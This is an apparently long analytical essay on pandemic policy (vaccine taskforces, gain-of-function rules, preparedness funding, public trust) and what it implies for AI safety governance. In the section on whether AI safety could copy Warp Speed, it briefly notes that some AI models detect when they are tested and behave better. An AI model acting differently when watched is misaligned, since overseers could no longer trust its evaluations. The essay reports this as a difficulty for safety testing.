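A developer normally tests a vaccine on fewer than 100 people, then on up to several hundred, then on thousands, and waits for each result before starting the next phase. Two companies told Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that developers follow this order partly to limit financial risk, because the later phases are especially expensive. Most of the time companies saved in 2020 came from taking financial risks rather than skipping tests. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), they combined phases or ran them at the same time, did some animal studies alongside human trials, and began large-scale manufacture before they knew whether their vaccines worked. They still gathered early safety data from small groups before the largest trials, and regulators looked at about two months of monitoring after the second dose.

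Governments took on much of that financial risk, mainly through two programmes that AI policymakers later cited.

| | Operation Warp Speed (United States) | Vaccine Taskforce (United Kingdom) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Announced on 15 May 2020 | Set up in April 2020 |
| Run by | Health and defence departments | Business department |
| Aim | 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021 | Vaccines for everyone who needed them, as soon as practicable |
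| Vaccines backed | Six, of three types | Seven, of four types |
| Money | About $13 billion committed by the end of 2020, at least $20 billion by 14 March 2021 | £5.2 billion budget agreed in July 2020 |
| First authorization | 11 December 2020 | 2 December 2020 |

GAO's *COVID-19 Vaccines* explains that the American awards up to June 2020 mostly paid for development and trials, while those from July mostly paid for manufacture or doses. Pfizer took no American money for development, but it accepted an order for 100 million doses, worth nearly $2 billion if regulators authorized the vaccine. The programme met its deadline for first doses but fell well short of its target for quantity, with 63.7 million doses released by the end of January 2021.

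Britain's taskforce was the idea of Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, who wanted a dedicated team outside the health department. Its first civil servants knew little about the drug industry, according to another witness statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). In May the prime minister appointed Kate Bingham, who had spent her career investing in drug companies, to chair the taskforce. By 8 December it had signed contracts with five companies and agreed to pay them £914 million up front, before any vaccine had approval. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) reports that only one of the five contracts provided for a full refund if the vaccine failed.

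The taskforce backed several vaccines because it expected most to fail. It gave each candidate a 5 to 10 per cent chance of proving safe and effective, according to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023). With seven independent candidates, the chance of at least one success would have been 30 to 52 per cent (1 − 0.95⁷ to 1 − 0.9⁷). But all seven relied on the immune system's response to the spike protein, so they would probably have failed together if that had been the wrong target.

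British regulators eventually approved all seven vaccines, though some came too late to be much use. The taskforce had picked the strongest of about 190 candidates, so these should have done better than average, but the experts were still far too pessimistic. Martin found that predictions about lockdowns were also too pessimistic.

In June 2020 officials put the chance of developing and delivering a vaccine on schedule at between 26 and 77 per cent, and ministers still committed billions of pounds. This was a much better decision under uncertainty than those of January and February, but by then tens of thousands of people in Britain had died. The vaccine programmes were a strong but late reaction, and they worked because scientists had already done the slow part of the work.

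In her *Module 4 Chair's Statement* (April 2026), Hallett calls the vaccines one of the success stories of the pandemic. She cites an estimate that they had saved almost 450,000 lives in England by March 2023. She attributes the success to decades of research, the taskforce, and the willingness to fund vaccines that might fail.

### Britain's AI taskforces

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. Foundation models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are AI systems that developers train on huge amounts of data and can adapt to many tasks. The government's announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, presented the new body as modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce. But its job was much less clear than the Vaccine Taskforce's, because it was supposed to build up national AI capabilities,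 spread the technology through the economy and public services, and make Britain a leader in AI safety.

By June safety had become the priority. The government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair, and he reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government said the body would have the same "agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce. This somewhat misdescribes the Vaccine Taskforce. A panel of four ministers had approved every vaccine deal, so its advantage was quick access to ministers rather than freedom to spend without their approval.

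AI companies had promised the new AI taskforce early or priority access to their models for safety research. The promise was voluntary, and no law allowed the taskforce to demand a model or delay its release. The Vaccine Taskforce could not give orders to drug companies either, but it had £5.2 billion to spend and the companies wanted its business. The AI taskforce started with about a fiftieth of that sum, and it was asking companies for access rather than buying from them.

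The AI taskforce has lasted longer than the bodies it copied. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) reports that the American vaccine partnership dissolved and handed its work to the health department. The Vaccine Taskforce closed in September 2022. The AI taskforce became the permanent AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It mostly tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and studies how to make them safer. A permanent body makes sense because each new model needs testing, whereas the Vaccine Taskforce had largely done its job once the country had enough doses.

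In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, set up another AI taskforce, chaired by Vallance, and again cited the Vaccine Taskforce as a model. According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the new taskforce's purpose is to transform public services and promote growth. Responsibility for the AI Security Institute moved to the same central office. Ministers evidently admire the Vaccine Taskforce for its speed and direct access to the prime minister, which are as useful for spreading AI as for making it safe.

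### Whether AI safety could have its own Warp Speed

Americans have made similar proposals. The Washington Examiner opinion article *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) discusses forecasts that artificial general intelligence will arrive before 2030, but concedes that they immediately run into the problem of defining the term. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* instead uses the wartime atomic bomb programme as its model. It proposes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose their plans in confidence and develop shared safety rules.

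*Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, by D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, puts the programme's cost at $18 billion and examines which of its features could work elsewhere, and for which needs. For AI safety, the features that matter most are probably the agreed target, the test of success and the reward.

Vaccine developers had a simple target. In June 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration told them that a vaccine should prevent at least half the cases of disease that would otherwise occur. AI safety has no equivalent target for alignment, its central problem, because researchers do not agree on what would count as solving it.

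Vaccines also had a clear test. Pfizer gave its vaccine to about half of some 43,000 volunteers and a placebo to the rest. Of the first 170 people to fall ill with COVID-19, 162 had received the placebo and eight the vaccine, so the vaccine had prevented about 95 per cent of cases (one minus 8/162). Trials like this need people in the placebo group to get sick, so the bad outbreaks of late 2020 produced a result sooner. Nobody can measure protection against an AI catastrophe by waiting for catastrophes in a comparison group. Some AI models can also detect that they are being tested and may behave better as a result, whereas a virus behaves the same way inside and outside a trial.

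Safety researchers have partial measures, such as how often a model helps with a forbidden request or attempts something it was told not to do. These help find faults, but a good score does not show that a more capable model will be safe.

Vaccine companies also stood to gain a great deal, because governments had promised to buy their doses. Pfizer's vaccine brought in more than $36 billion in 2021. AI companies have some reason to make their products safe, since customers dislike systems that leak data or delete files. But they earn more from making their products capable than from making them safe, and they would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe. The British government also agreed to cover vaccine companies' liability for side effects, and four of its first five contracts set no limit on the amount. This encouraged companies to supply vaccines quickly, but an AI company with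 the same protection would have less reason to be careful.

Supporters of crash programmes can answer that some AI safety problems have clear targets. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank where two of the Warp Speed researchers work, has proposed a national sprint to protect advanced AI systems from theft. The sprint would aim for Security Level 5, the highest on an existing scale, which is meant to withstand hackers working for the most capable governments. Engineers could check their progress by hiring people to attempt a break-in, and a government could pay for the result. This fits the vaccine model well, but the sprint would do nothing about an AI system that misbehaves while its owner is using it.

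Another answer, based on the British taskforce, is to build the missing test first. Hogarth's team wanted access to models partly to develop better evaluations, and a later programme could use these to measure its success. This is reasonable, but it implies that alignment research is closer to where coronavirus research was before 2017 than to where it was in 2020. For research at that earlier stage, the vaccine example supports long-term funding for many small projects over one very large one.

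Better tests of AI models would still lack the legal force of a vaccine trial. No company could sell a COVID-19 vaccine in Britain or the United States until a regulator had reviewed the trial results and authorized it. Neither country requires similar approval for a new AI model, so a company can release one that has done badly in the government's tests.

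## Gain-of-function research after the pandemic

Governments spent billions on vaccines during the pandemic but did much less about experiments that might start another one. In October 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned of existential risk from AI, wrote an essay about this contrast. He concluded that warning shots probably would not change much for AI either.

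The disputed experiments in gain-of-function research make a dangerous virus more lethal or better at spreading. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin announced that they had altered bird flu until it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. By then, bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed from one person to another.

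### Soares's argument

In early 2021, Soares urged people in effective altruism, a movement that supplies many of the field's researchers and much of its money, to do everything they could to improve how governments handle biological risks. He saw this effort as a practice run for AI. By late 2022 he thought the practice run had failed, and he argued roughly as follows.

1. COVID-19 was a warning shot on an enormous scale. It killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars.
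2. Restricting gain-of-function research after such a disaster is much easier than restricting AI. Few scientists do the dangerous experiments, governments often pay for them, and no large industry depends on them. AI companies have enormous economic reasons to rush ahead, and the case for expecting a catastrophe from AI is more abstract.
3. Governments did not restrict the research, even though people who understood the danger tried hard to persuade them.
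4. Strategists should therefore not expect a warning shot from AI to make governments restrain AI.

Instead of a ban, Soares would have accepted any comparable feat of coordination that experts on biological risk preferred. He also complained that governments were neglecting helpful work, such as building up vaccine manufacturing capacity.

His conclusion applied only to plans that depend on governments, so someone who believes that AI will go well without their help can ignore it. But anyone who expects governments to start acting sensibly after a warning shot has to explain why people arguing for sensible policy would be so much more effective in 2041 than they were in 2021.

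### Whether it matters where the virus came from

The argument depends only on whether risky experiments could cause a pandemic, not on whether a laboratory caused COVID-19. Laboratory accidents are common enough to make such a pandemic plausible. After health workers stopped the SARS outbreak in 2003, the virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing.

Gain-of-function research could be too dangerous even if COVID-19 did not come from a laboratory. If risky experiments had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic with as many excess deaths as COVID-19, they would cause about 22,000 deaths a year on average. Proof that COVID-19 came from a laboratory would be a reason to raise the estimate of that risk.

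Scientists and governments still disagree about the virus's origin. The main evidence for a natural origin is that many of the earliest known patients lived near or had links to a Wuhan market that sold live wild mammals. Researchers also found genetic material from the virus and from susceptible animals in the same market samples. However, nobody has found an infected animal from the market.

The case for a laboratory origin is mostly circumstantial. The Wuhan Institute of Virology collected bat coronaviruses and experimented on them. In 2018 it joined American scientists in proposing to add to such viruses a feature that the pandemic virus also has, but the US military agency they applied to turned them down. Chinese authorities have not released all the records that investigators want. But nobody has shown that the institute had the pandemic virus, or a close enough relative, before the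 outbreak. Even if the virus did escape from a laboratory, gain-of-function research might not be to blame, because a researcher could have caught a natural virus while collecting or studying it.

The Los Angeles Times opinion column *Trump administration renews its attack on Anthony Fauci with a discredited claim* (December 2026) argues that the evidence for a natural origin has grown steadily and that no scientific evidence of a laboratory leak has emerged. Many virologists would agree, but official bodies have been less certain. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely. That June, WHO's expert group said that the available evidence pointed towards animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory without more information from China. The Trump administration presents a leak as the true origin.

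Soares can leave open whether a laboratory caused the pandemic, but many of the politicians who later restricted gain-of-function research did so because they believed that one had.

### Replies to Soares

Soares's argument assumes that anyone who fails at an easy task will also fail at a harder one of the same kind. Kokotajlo, who had asked in March 2020 whether AI would produce any warning shots, said the only viable counterargument he had heard was that governments are so large and varied that one might fail at an easy task and still succeed at a harder one. He suggested that this left perhaps a 10 per cent chance that governments would behave sensibly about AI. He added that the pandemic was only one example.

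Britain's record in 2020 supports the point about variety, since the same government locked down late but bought vaccines well. But 10 per cent is only a small disagreement with Soares.

Another commenter thought Soares had begun by expecting governments to be rational and had called them hopeless when they were not. They listed strong responses to other dangers, some of which had not yet caused any harm. The United States reacted forcefully to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Governments and companies fixed programs that stored years as two digits and might have failed in 2000. Under the Nunn–Lugar programme, which began in 1991, the United States paid to secure and dismantle nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union. NASA tracks asteroids that might hit the Earth. According to the commenter, a strong response depends on factors such as whether the danger threatens decision-makers personally,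 how sudden the harm is and whether somebody has a policy ready.

No government had to stop a profitable technology in any of these cases. The owners of faulty computers had their own reasons to fix them, and the former Soviet states accepted American money to get rid of weapons. The Montreal Protocol, which the commenter did not list, is a harder case for Soares because it phased out chemicals that companies sold at a profit. But those companies could sell substitutes, and nobody has a safe substitute for the most powerful AI systems.

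Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at MIRI, replied that Soares never claimed governments do nothing right. Soares thought making powerful AI safe was much harder than anything governments had achieved, including their successes with nuclear weapons and the Y2K bug. A plan that relies heavily on governments therefore needs clear signs that outsiders can get at least one of them to perform better than any government ever has. The pandemic was probably the best chance anyone would get to test this, and governments had not even matched their own earlier record. Bensinger still thought it was worth trying to improve how governments respond, but he preferred plans that would still work if governments failed. Soares had more hope for companies, which he thought were also far from good enough, but closer than governments.

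Bensinger also quoted Yudkowsky on why nuclear weapons are a poor precedent. A few great powers controlled the technology, and none of them wanted it to spread. Unlike a bomb, he argued, AI would make its owner richer as it became more powerful, until at some unpredictable point it destroyed the world.

This defence makes the pandemic less important as evidence. If handling AI is harder than anything governments have ever done, there is reason to doubt they will manage it, whatever they did about virus research. Bensinger himself called the conclusion overdetermined. But someone who thinks modest regulation could make AI reasonably safe has little reason to accept his standard. Soares had considered the possibility that governments might not need to do much, and said he did not really understand why anyone believed it.

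Soares had more sympathy for the objection that effective altruists had only begun working on pandemic policy a few years earlier, and that their advisers were still junior but might hold senior posts in 20 years. He doubted that sensible advisers make much difference, but admitted he knew of no decisive test.

Soares had reached his verdict less than three years after the pandemic began, and a commenter who works on improving institutions thought he had given up too early. Campaigners outside effective altruism normally allow six to ten years for a major law and expect several failures along the way. The philanthropic organization Arnold Ventures had spent eight years and $100 million on a campaign that helped win the right for Medicare, the American health programme for older people, to negotiate drug prices.

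Readers also questioned how hard anyone had tried to get the research restricted. When one asked what the "valiant effort" had consisted of, the reply was mostly about preparedness funding that was dropped from an American spending bill. Another noted that nobody had listed any campaigns, or even policy papers. If few people asked governments to restrict the research, the lack of restrictions is better evidence of how little advocates did than of how governments respond to pressure.

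By contrast, someone who had worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic reported that policy was easy to influence. They thought the work was effective and neglected, and were disappointed only that more people were not doing it. This is one person's impression, and small successes would not meet Bensinger's standard, but it counts against the claim that nobody could achieve anything.

### American policy since 2014

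The United States had already restricted gain-of-function research once, before the pandemic.

| Date | Federal action | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Held back money for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
| December 2017 | Review framework | Let funding resume, with a health department panel weighing the riskiest proposals |
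| December 2022 | Act of Congress | Barred the health department from funding foreign research on pandemic pathogens in countries of concern |
| May 2024 | Wider review policy | Required review of many more pathogens and experiments from May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Executive order | Suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and ordered a new policy |
| July 2026 | New policy | Prohibited that funding and created a review body for doubtful cases |

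The 2014 pause followed a series of accidents at government laboratories that summer, including one in which dozens of staff may have been exposed to live anthrax. The government acted within months of these accidents, which killed no one, but took years to act after a pandemic that killed millions. One reason may be that in 2014 the laboratories were clearly at fault.

The pause was also incomplete. Francis Collins, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, later said that ten of the 21 projects it covered received exemptions. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reports a long-standing complaint that neither the pause nor the policies that replaced it stopped the most dangerous experiments.

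When Soares wrote, the United States already had a weak review process. The government tightened it in 2024 and gave institutions until 6 May 2025 to comply. COGR, an association of American research universities, said the new policy "vastly expands" the range of work that needed review and complained about the burden on researchers.

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to replace that policy. NIH issued its first instructions two days later in its *Implementation Update* (2025). In June it ended support for dangerous gain-of-function projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest. NIH also refused to consider exemptions, which made this suspension stricter than the 2014 pause. Most domestic projects were suspended rather than permanently ended, although the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective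 immediately’* reported that the agency was terminating all funding for such work.

The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, but they took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, announced it eight days later in the agency's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), calling it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

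The policy counts research as dangerous if it could seriously damage society and it seeks, achieves or substantially risks one of seven outcomes. These include making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. The policy can apply to any biological agent, whereas earlier rules relied mostly on lists of pathogens, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

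A new review body has to examine any experiment that might produce one of the seven outcomes but does not clearly carry a substantial risk of doing so. The reviewers cannot approve dangerous research on the grounds that it is useful. They can approve an experiment only if they conclude that it does not meet the definition of dangerous research, if necessary after the scientists change it. According to a footnote in the policy, however, officials should weigh a project's contribution to vaccines and treatments against its potential harm, so deciding whether research meets the definition will require judgement.

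Scientists must classify their own proposals in writing. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists declare harmless. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has criticized risky experiments for years, welcomed the prohibition in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. He expects it to stop work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, as well as attempts to recreate the 1918 influenza virus.

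By late 2026 agencies had still not fully implemented the policy. They had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to publish detailed guidance. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still had the policy under future changes and included no NIH guidance on it. NIH may still have met the deadline, since such lists can be out of date.

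The guidance will also loosen one restriction. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that the suspension will end once the guidance and the review body are in place. Projects flagged as potentially dangerous can then go to review, and some may resume.

In August 2026, NIH also proposed stricter laboratory safety rules. Its draft policy, *Request for Comment* (2026), would extend NIH's rules on genetically modified material to all biological hazards while cutting paperwork for low-risk work.

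### Other countries

Action elsewhere has been less dramatic. Before the pandemic, European Union countries already required laboratories to get official consent before doing the riskiest work with genetically modified microbes, whoever funded it. China passed a biosecurity law in October 2020 that requires approval or registration for riskier biotechnology research. In May 2025 WHO's member states adopted a pandemic agreement that calls for better management of laboratory risks but does not ban any type of experiment.

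These measures weaken the claim that nothing happened outside the United States. None is close to a worldwide ban, though, and Soares had asked for coordination on roughly that scale. The American policy encourages other governments to end the research, but it directly influences foreign laboratories only through American grants.

### Whether the research is worth the risk

Soares described the forces behind gain-of-function research as about "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool and might be helpful". Many microbiologists disagree. If he is right, a ban would do almost no harm, and only incompetence could explain why governments failed to impose one.

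Supporters of this research argue that altering a pathogen in a laboratory can show which mutations to look for in nature, how a virus might escape a vaccine and which treatments will still work. The work on MERS shows how a broad restriction could obstruct such research. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so scientists gave mice the human version of the protein that the virus attaches to, then adapted the virus until it made them seriously ill. This let the scientists test vaccines and drugs, but it also made a dangerous virus more harmful to a mammal. The 2014 pause held up some of this research until NIH exempted it.

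The American Society for Microbiology criticized the breadth of the 2026 policy. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service, that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps detect and treat illness (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). He also called the policy a step towards holding other countries to American standards.

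Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes a hospital's infection-prevention director as saying that ending the funding completely would undermine the country's main defence against new diseases. That claim is too strong, because most research on vaccines, treatments and the spread of disease does not involve making a pathogen more dangerous. Defenders of the riskiest experiments need evidence about those experiments in particular.

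If a natural pandemic as bad as COVID-19 happens once every 50 years, and the riskiest experiments make each one 1 per cent less deadly, the experiments save about 4,400 lives a year on average. A ban would then prevent more deaths than it caused only if the experiments had more than about a one in 5,000 chance each year of starting such a pandemic. Experts disagree enormously about the real chance, and nobody has a reliable figure for the benefit.

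So a government could decline to ban the research without being irrational. This weakens Soares's claim that the case was easy, but it does not excuse governments for leaving a weak review process mostly unchanged for years.

### How the restrictions affect the argument

Shortly after Soares published his essay, a commenter asked whether he would think warning shots more useful if governments restricted gain-of-function research within the next year, and added that policy takes a very long time. By October 2023, Congress had passed its restriction on foreign research, and Florida had banned research that enhances potential pandemic pathogens. But most of the experiments that worried Soares could still receive federal money, so governments failed the commenter's test, if a year was a fair amount of time to give them.

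Soares and Yudkowsky restated the argument in August 2025 in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of MIRI's online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They took no position on whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. They argued that even a remote chance that risky research had just killed millions of people should have been enough to get the most dangerous experiments banned, especially as few people do them and the benefits had been negligible. Instead, gain-of-function research continued "largely unfettered" around the world, and they feared that political conflict had made a solution harder to reach.

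By then NIH had already suspended its dangerous projects. In a footnote, Soares and Yudkowsky acknowledged that the United States seemed inclined to stop publicly funding the research, but said there had been little to no global coordination. The footnote is important because they wrote in the main text that no strong reaction had occurred, when NIH, the largest public funder of biomedical research, was in the middle of one. Their point about coordination is still fair.

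The American restrictions contradict Soares's claim that governments did approximately nothing. They are consistent with the commenter's claim that reform takes six to ten years, since the executive order came a little over five years after the pandemic began and the detailed policy came more than a year after that. In a gradual takeoff, AI might change completely in that time, so a response that takes six years could be useless for AI even if it could be good policy for viruses.

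Politics had also changed. Suspicion of a laboratory leak had become a popular cause among Republicans, and Trump returned to office with officials who had long been angry about the handling of the pandemic. Bhattacharya had promised stricter oversight at his confirmation hearing, and in November 2026 he asked a journal to investigate a 2020 paper that had argued for a natural origin, according to the Los Angeles Times. His agency was also unusually willing to cut off scientists. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* reports that it ended more than 2,500 grants of all kinds between March and June 2025. Political conflict may have made worldwide agreement harder, but it helped produce the ban in the United States.

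Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar mechanism in the same restatement. After the attacks of September 2001, the American government overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. A minor AI disaster could likewise lead to a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) if people in government were ready to press for one. But a disaster can also help people with other plans. They suggest that if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that they had to build better AI quickly for defence. They therefore advise preparing now instead of waiting for a disaster to change people's minds.

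Presidents have repeatedly rewritten the federal rules since 2014. A later administration could replace the new policy too, unless Congress makes the ban permanent.

The way the United States restricted the research is also hard to copy for AI. Most of the affected scientists depend on federal grants, so the government could stop their work by withholding money, but AI companies raise their money from investors and customers. Privately funded laboratories are a closer comparison, and the federal government has done much less to restrict them. Under the federal policy, an institution that receives any federal life-science money must also evaluate its privately funded experiments and report the dangerous ones. The policy only encourages other institutions to adopt similar oversight. Its drafters said that stopping all such research would take a new law, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) noted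 that November that a working group had yet to explore the options.

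## Preparedness and polarization after the pandemic

Stockpiles, laboratories and vaccine factories are much less contentious than a ban on experiments. If the pandemic was going to lead governments to prepare at all for the next one, funding these should have been the easiest step. Several people who worried about AI made predictions about this in March 2020.

### Forecasts from March 2020

Kokotajlo's *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* counts only events that would convince most sceptics. Christiano thought this was a high bar. He wrote that COVID-19 would probably not meet it for existential risk from pandemics, and that warning shots from AI might not work much better.

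Kokotajlo answered that it was too early to say. He expected that if the virus killed millions, most people would see how incompetent society had been and would then support more funding for preparedness, even if they had been indifferent before.

One LessWrong reader was also hopeful, suggesting that the world would take pandemics much more seriously from then on. Before surveying organizations that work on existential biological risks, SoGive, a group that advises donors, predicted more donors, better laboratory security and higher government spending, though probably not as much as was needed. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, however, thought there was a good chance that the new interest would fade within a few years and have little lasting effect.

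The virus did kill millions, and Kokotajlo was right about public opinion, at least at first. In a poll by Harvard and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation in early 2021, 71 per cent of Americans favoured substantially more federal spending on public health. Christiano's forecast is harder to check, because it was about people's views on pandemics that could end civilization. But respondents give up nothing by supporting spending in a poll, and what Congress did next fits Christiano's low expectations better.

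### What Congress paid for

At the end of March 2021, President Biden asked for $30 billion over four years to protect Americans from future pandemics. According to Common Dreams (2021), the money would have paid for vaccine and drug production, trained staff, a larger national stockpile and research on vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. By that summer, Democrats were considering cuts to the proposed funding. Tom Frieden, a former head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told The Hill that "we will not have another moment like this in our lifetimes".

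| Date | Proposal | Money for pandemic preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | American Jobs Plan | $30 billion over four years |
| September 2021 | White House preparedness plan | $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, starting with $15 billion |
| Autumn 2021 | Build Back Better bill | $10 billion |
| August 2022 | Inflation Reduction Act | None |

Buntz (2021) reports that about $24 billion of the September plan was for vaccines. The $10 billion figure comes from The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness*. Counts that include the public health workforce are higher, such as the $51.8 billion that KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021) gives for the original House bill.

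Build Back Better needed the vote of every Democratic senator, and in December 2021 Joe Manchin of West Virginia refused to support it. Goodkind (2021) reports that his reasons for opposing such a large spending plan included inflation and the pandemic. The Inflation Reduction Act, which he supported, kept much of the climate spending but dropped the preparedness money. In March 2022 congressional leaders also removed $15.6 billion for fighting COVID-19 from a government funding bill. Much of that money was meant to secure supplies, according to MM+M, a trade magazine for medical marketing.

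Manchin was objecting to a $1.75 trillion package in which preparedness was less than 1 per cent of the cost. Hardly anyone argued against preparing for pandemics, but the negotiators cared more about the other things in the bill.

The $30 billion request was small compared with the losses it might have prevented. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that the pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion. If such a pandemic comes once every 50 years, the expected cost over four years is about $1.3 trillion, so the $30 billion would pay for itself if it reduced that cost by 2.3 per cent.

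Congress did fund some preparedness measures. The American Rescue Plan of March 2021 included about $7.7 billion for public health workers, most of it temporary. In December 2022 Congress raised the annual budget of BARDA, the agency that buys and develops emergency medicines, from $745 million to $950 million, and gave the national stockpile another $120 million a year. It also created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, which had almost no staff left by the middle of 2025. The Biden administration moved $5 billion of existing pandemic money into better COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. These were improvements, but the permanent increases were small compared with the original request.

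The Trump administration then turned against the technology behind the most successful vaccines. In May 2025 the health department cancelled awards to Moderna worth up to $766 million, mainly for a bird flu vaccine. That August it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million and said BARDA would start no new ones. In December CEPI, the international fund that had supported Oxford's MERS work, agreed to put up to $54 million into Moderna's bird flu vaccine. Fading memory of the pandemic does not explain the administration's decision, since Trump had launched Operation Warp Speed, his government's clearest success, five years earlier.

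### The Pandemic Agreement and the American withdrawal

In December 2021, WHO's member states started negotiating a treaty on pandemics. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to none with 11 abstentions. It commits governments to better surveillance, stronger health systems and a fairer distribution of vaccines.

Governments left the hardest part of the pandemic agreement to an annex and gave themselves until May 2026 to settle the details. Under the annex, countries that find a dangerous pathogen would share samples and genetic data quickly, and drug companies that join the system would give WHO access to 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic, at least half of it free. Poorer countries want guaranteed supplies in exchange for their data, while countries with large drug industries want to protect their companies' patents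 and freedom to negotiate. The agreement cannot open for signature without the annex, and it takes effect only after 60 countries have ratified it.

The United States took no part in the vote. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump ordered the country to leave WHO, and gave the organization's handling of COVID-19 as the first reason. The withdrawal took effect a year later. The United States had been WHO's largest funder, and WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21 per cent.

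The pandemic helped produce a treaty to strengthen international cooperation, as well as the main US argument for leaving WHO, which runs the treaty. The treaty is still evidence that governments learned something. More than 120 of them supported it without the United States, and other member states agreed to raise their compulsory contributions to WHO by 20 per cent.

### Ord's missing panic

In *The Precipice*, Ord wrote that people would unite against a clear and present danger, such as an asteroid on course to hit the Earth. By early 2024, in *The Precipice Revisited*, he had become less confident. People showed some unity at the start of the pandemic, but as it dragged on, they divided along existing national and political lines. He concluded that a common threat brings perhaps a few months of unity, and that people need to use those months well.

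Specialists in biological risk had expected governments to go through a cycle of panic and neglect. A frightened government spends more on caution than it can sustain, then moves the money elsewhere as the memory of the disaster fades. The specialists therefore planned to act during the panic, persuading governments to prepare for many kinds of pandemic instead of another COVID-19 and protecting the money so that later politicians could not easily divert it.

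Governments panicked about COVID-19 but hardly at all about future pandemics. American relief laws alone cost trillions of dollars, but very little of that money was for defences against the next pandemic. Ord judged such spending "disappointingly weak" in Britain and worse in the United States.

Smaller threats have produced the panic stage that Ord expected. In November 2005 President George W. Bush asked for $7.1 billion to prepare for a bird flu pandemic, though the virus had not infected anyone in the United States. Congress approved about $6.1 billion within eight months. Bush's request was for emergency money and had support from both parties, whereas Biden's was a small item in a bill that no Republican supported. Congress had also just spent trillions on COVID-19 when it considered Biden's request. A very large disaster may use up money and attention that would have gone to prevention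 after a smaller one.

Ord did think the pandemic had worked as a warning shot in one sense. People could now imagine living through a catastrophe that upends daily life around the world, which had been almost unthinkable in 2019. They could still be unwilling to pay to prevent one, which is roughly the position Christiano had expected the sceptics to reach.

### Trust in health agencies and vaccines

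American polls support Ord's estimate of a few months. In April 2020, 83 per cent of Americans said in a KFF poll that they trusted the CDC at least a fair amount for reliable information about the virus. By September, the share had fallen to 67 per cent. It fell from 90 to 60 per cent among Republicans and from 86 to 74 per cent among Democrats. Trust among Democrats fell again after Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, took charge of the health department in 2025. By January 2026, fewer than half of Americans trusted the CDC for information about vaccines.

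Trust in doctors also fell. Roy Perlis and colleagues surveyed more than 440,000 American adults and found that the share with a lot of trust in physicians and hospitals dropped from about 72 per cent in April 2020 to 40 per cent in January 2024. Starting in April 2020, when people were applauding hospital staff from their windows, probably makes the decline look larger. Respondents with less trust were also less likely to have been vaccinated, though this does not show which came first.

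The political division appears to have cost lives. Jacob Wallace and colleagues compared deaths among registered voters in Florida and Ohio. After every adult could get a vaccine, the excess death rate was 43 per cent higher among Republicans than among Democrats. The gap was concentrated in counties with low vaccination rates. The researchers did not know which individuals had been vaccinated, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

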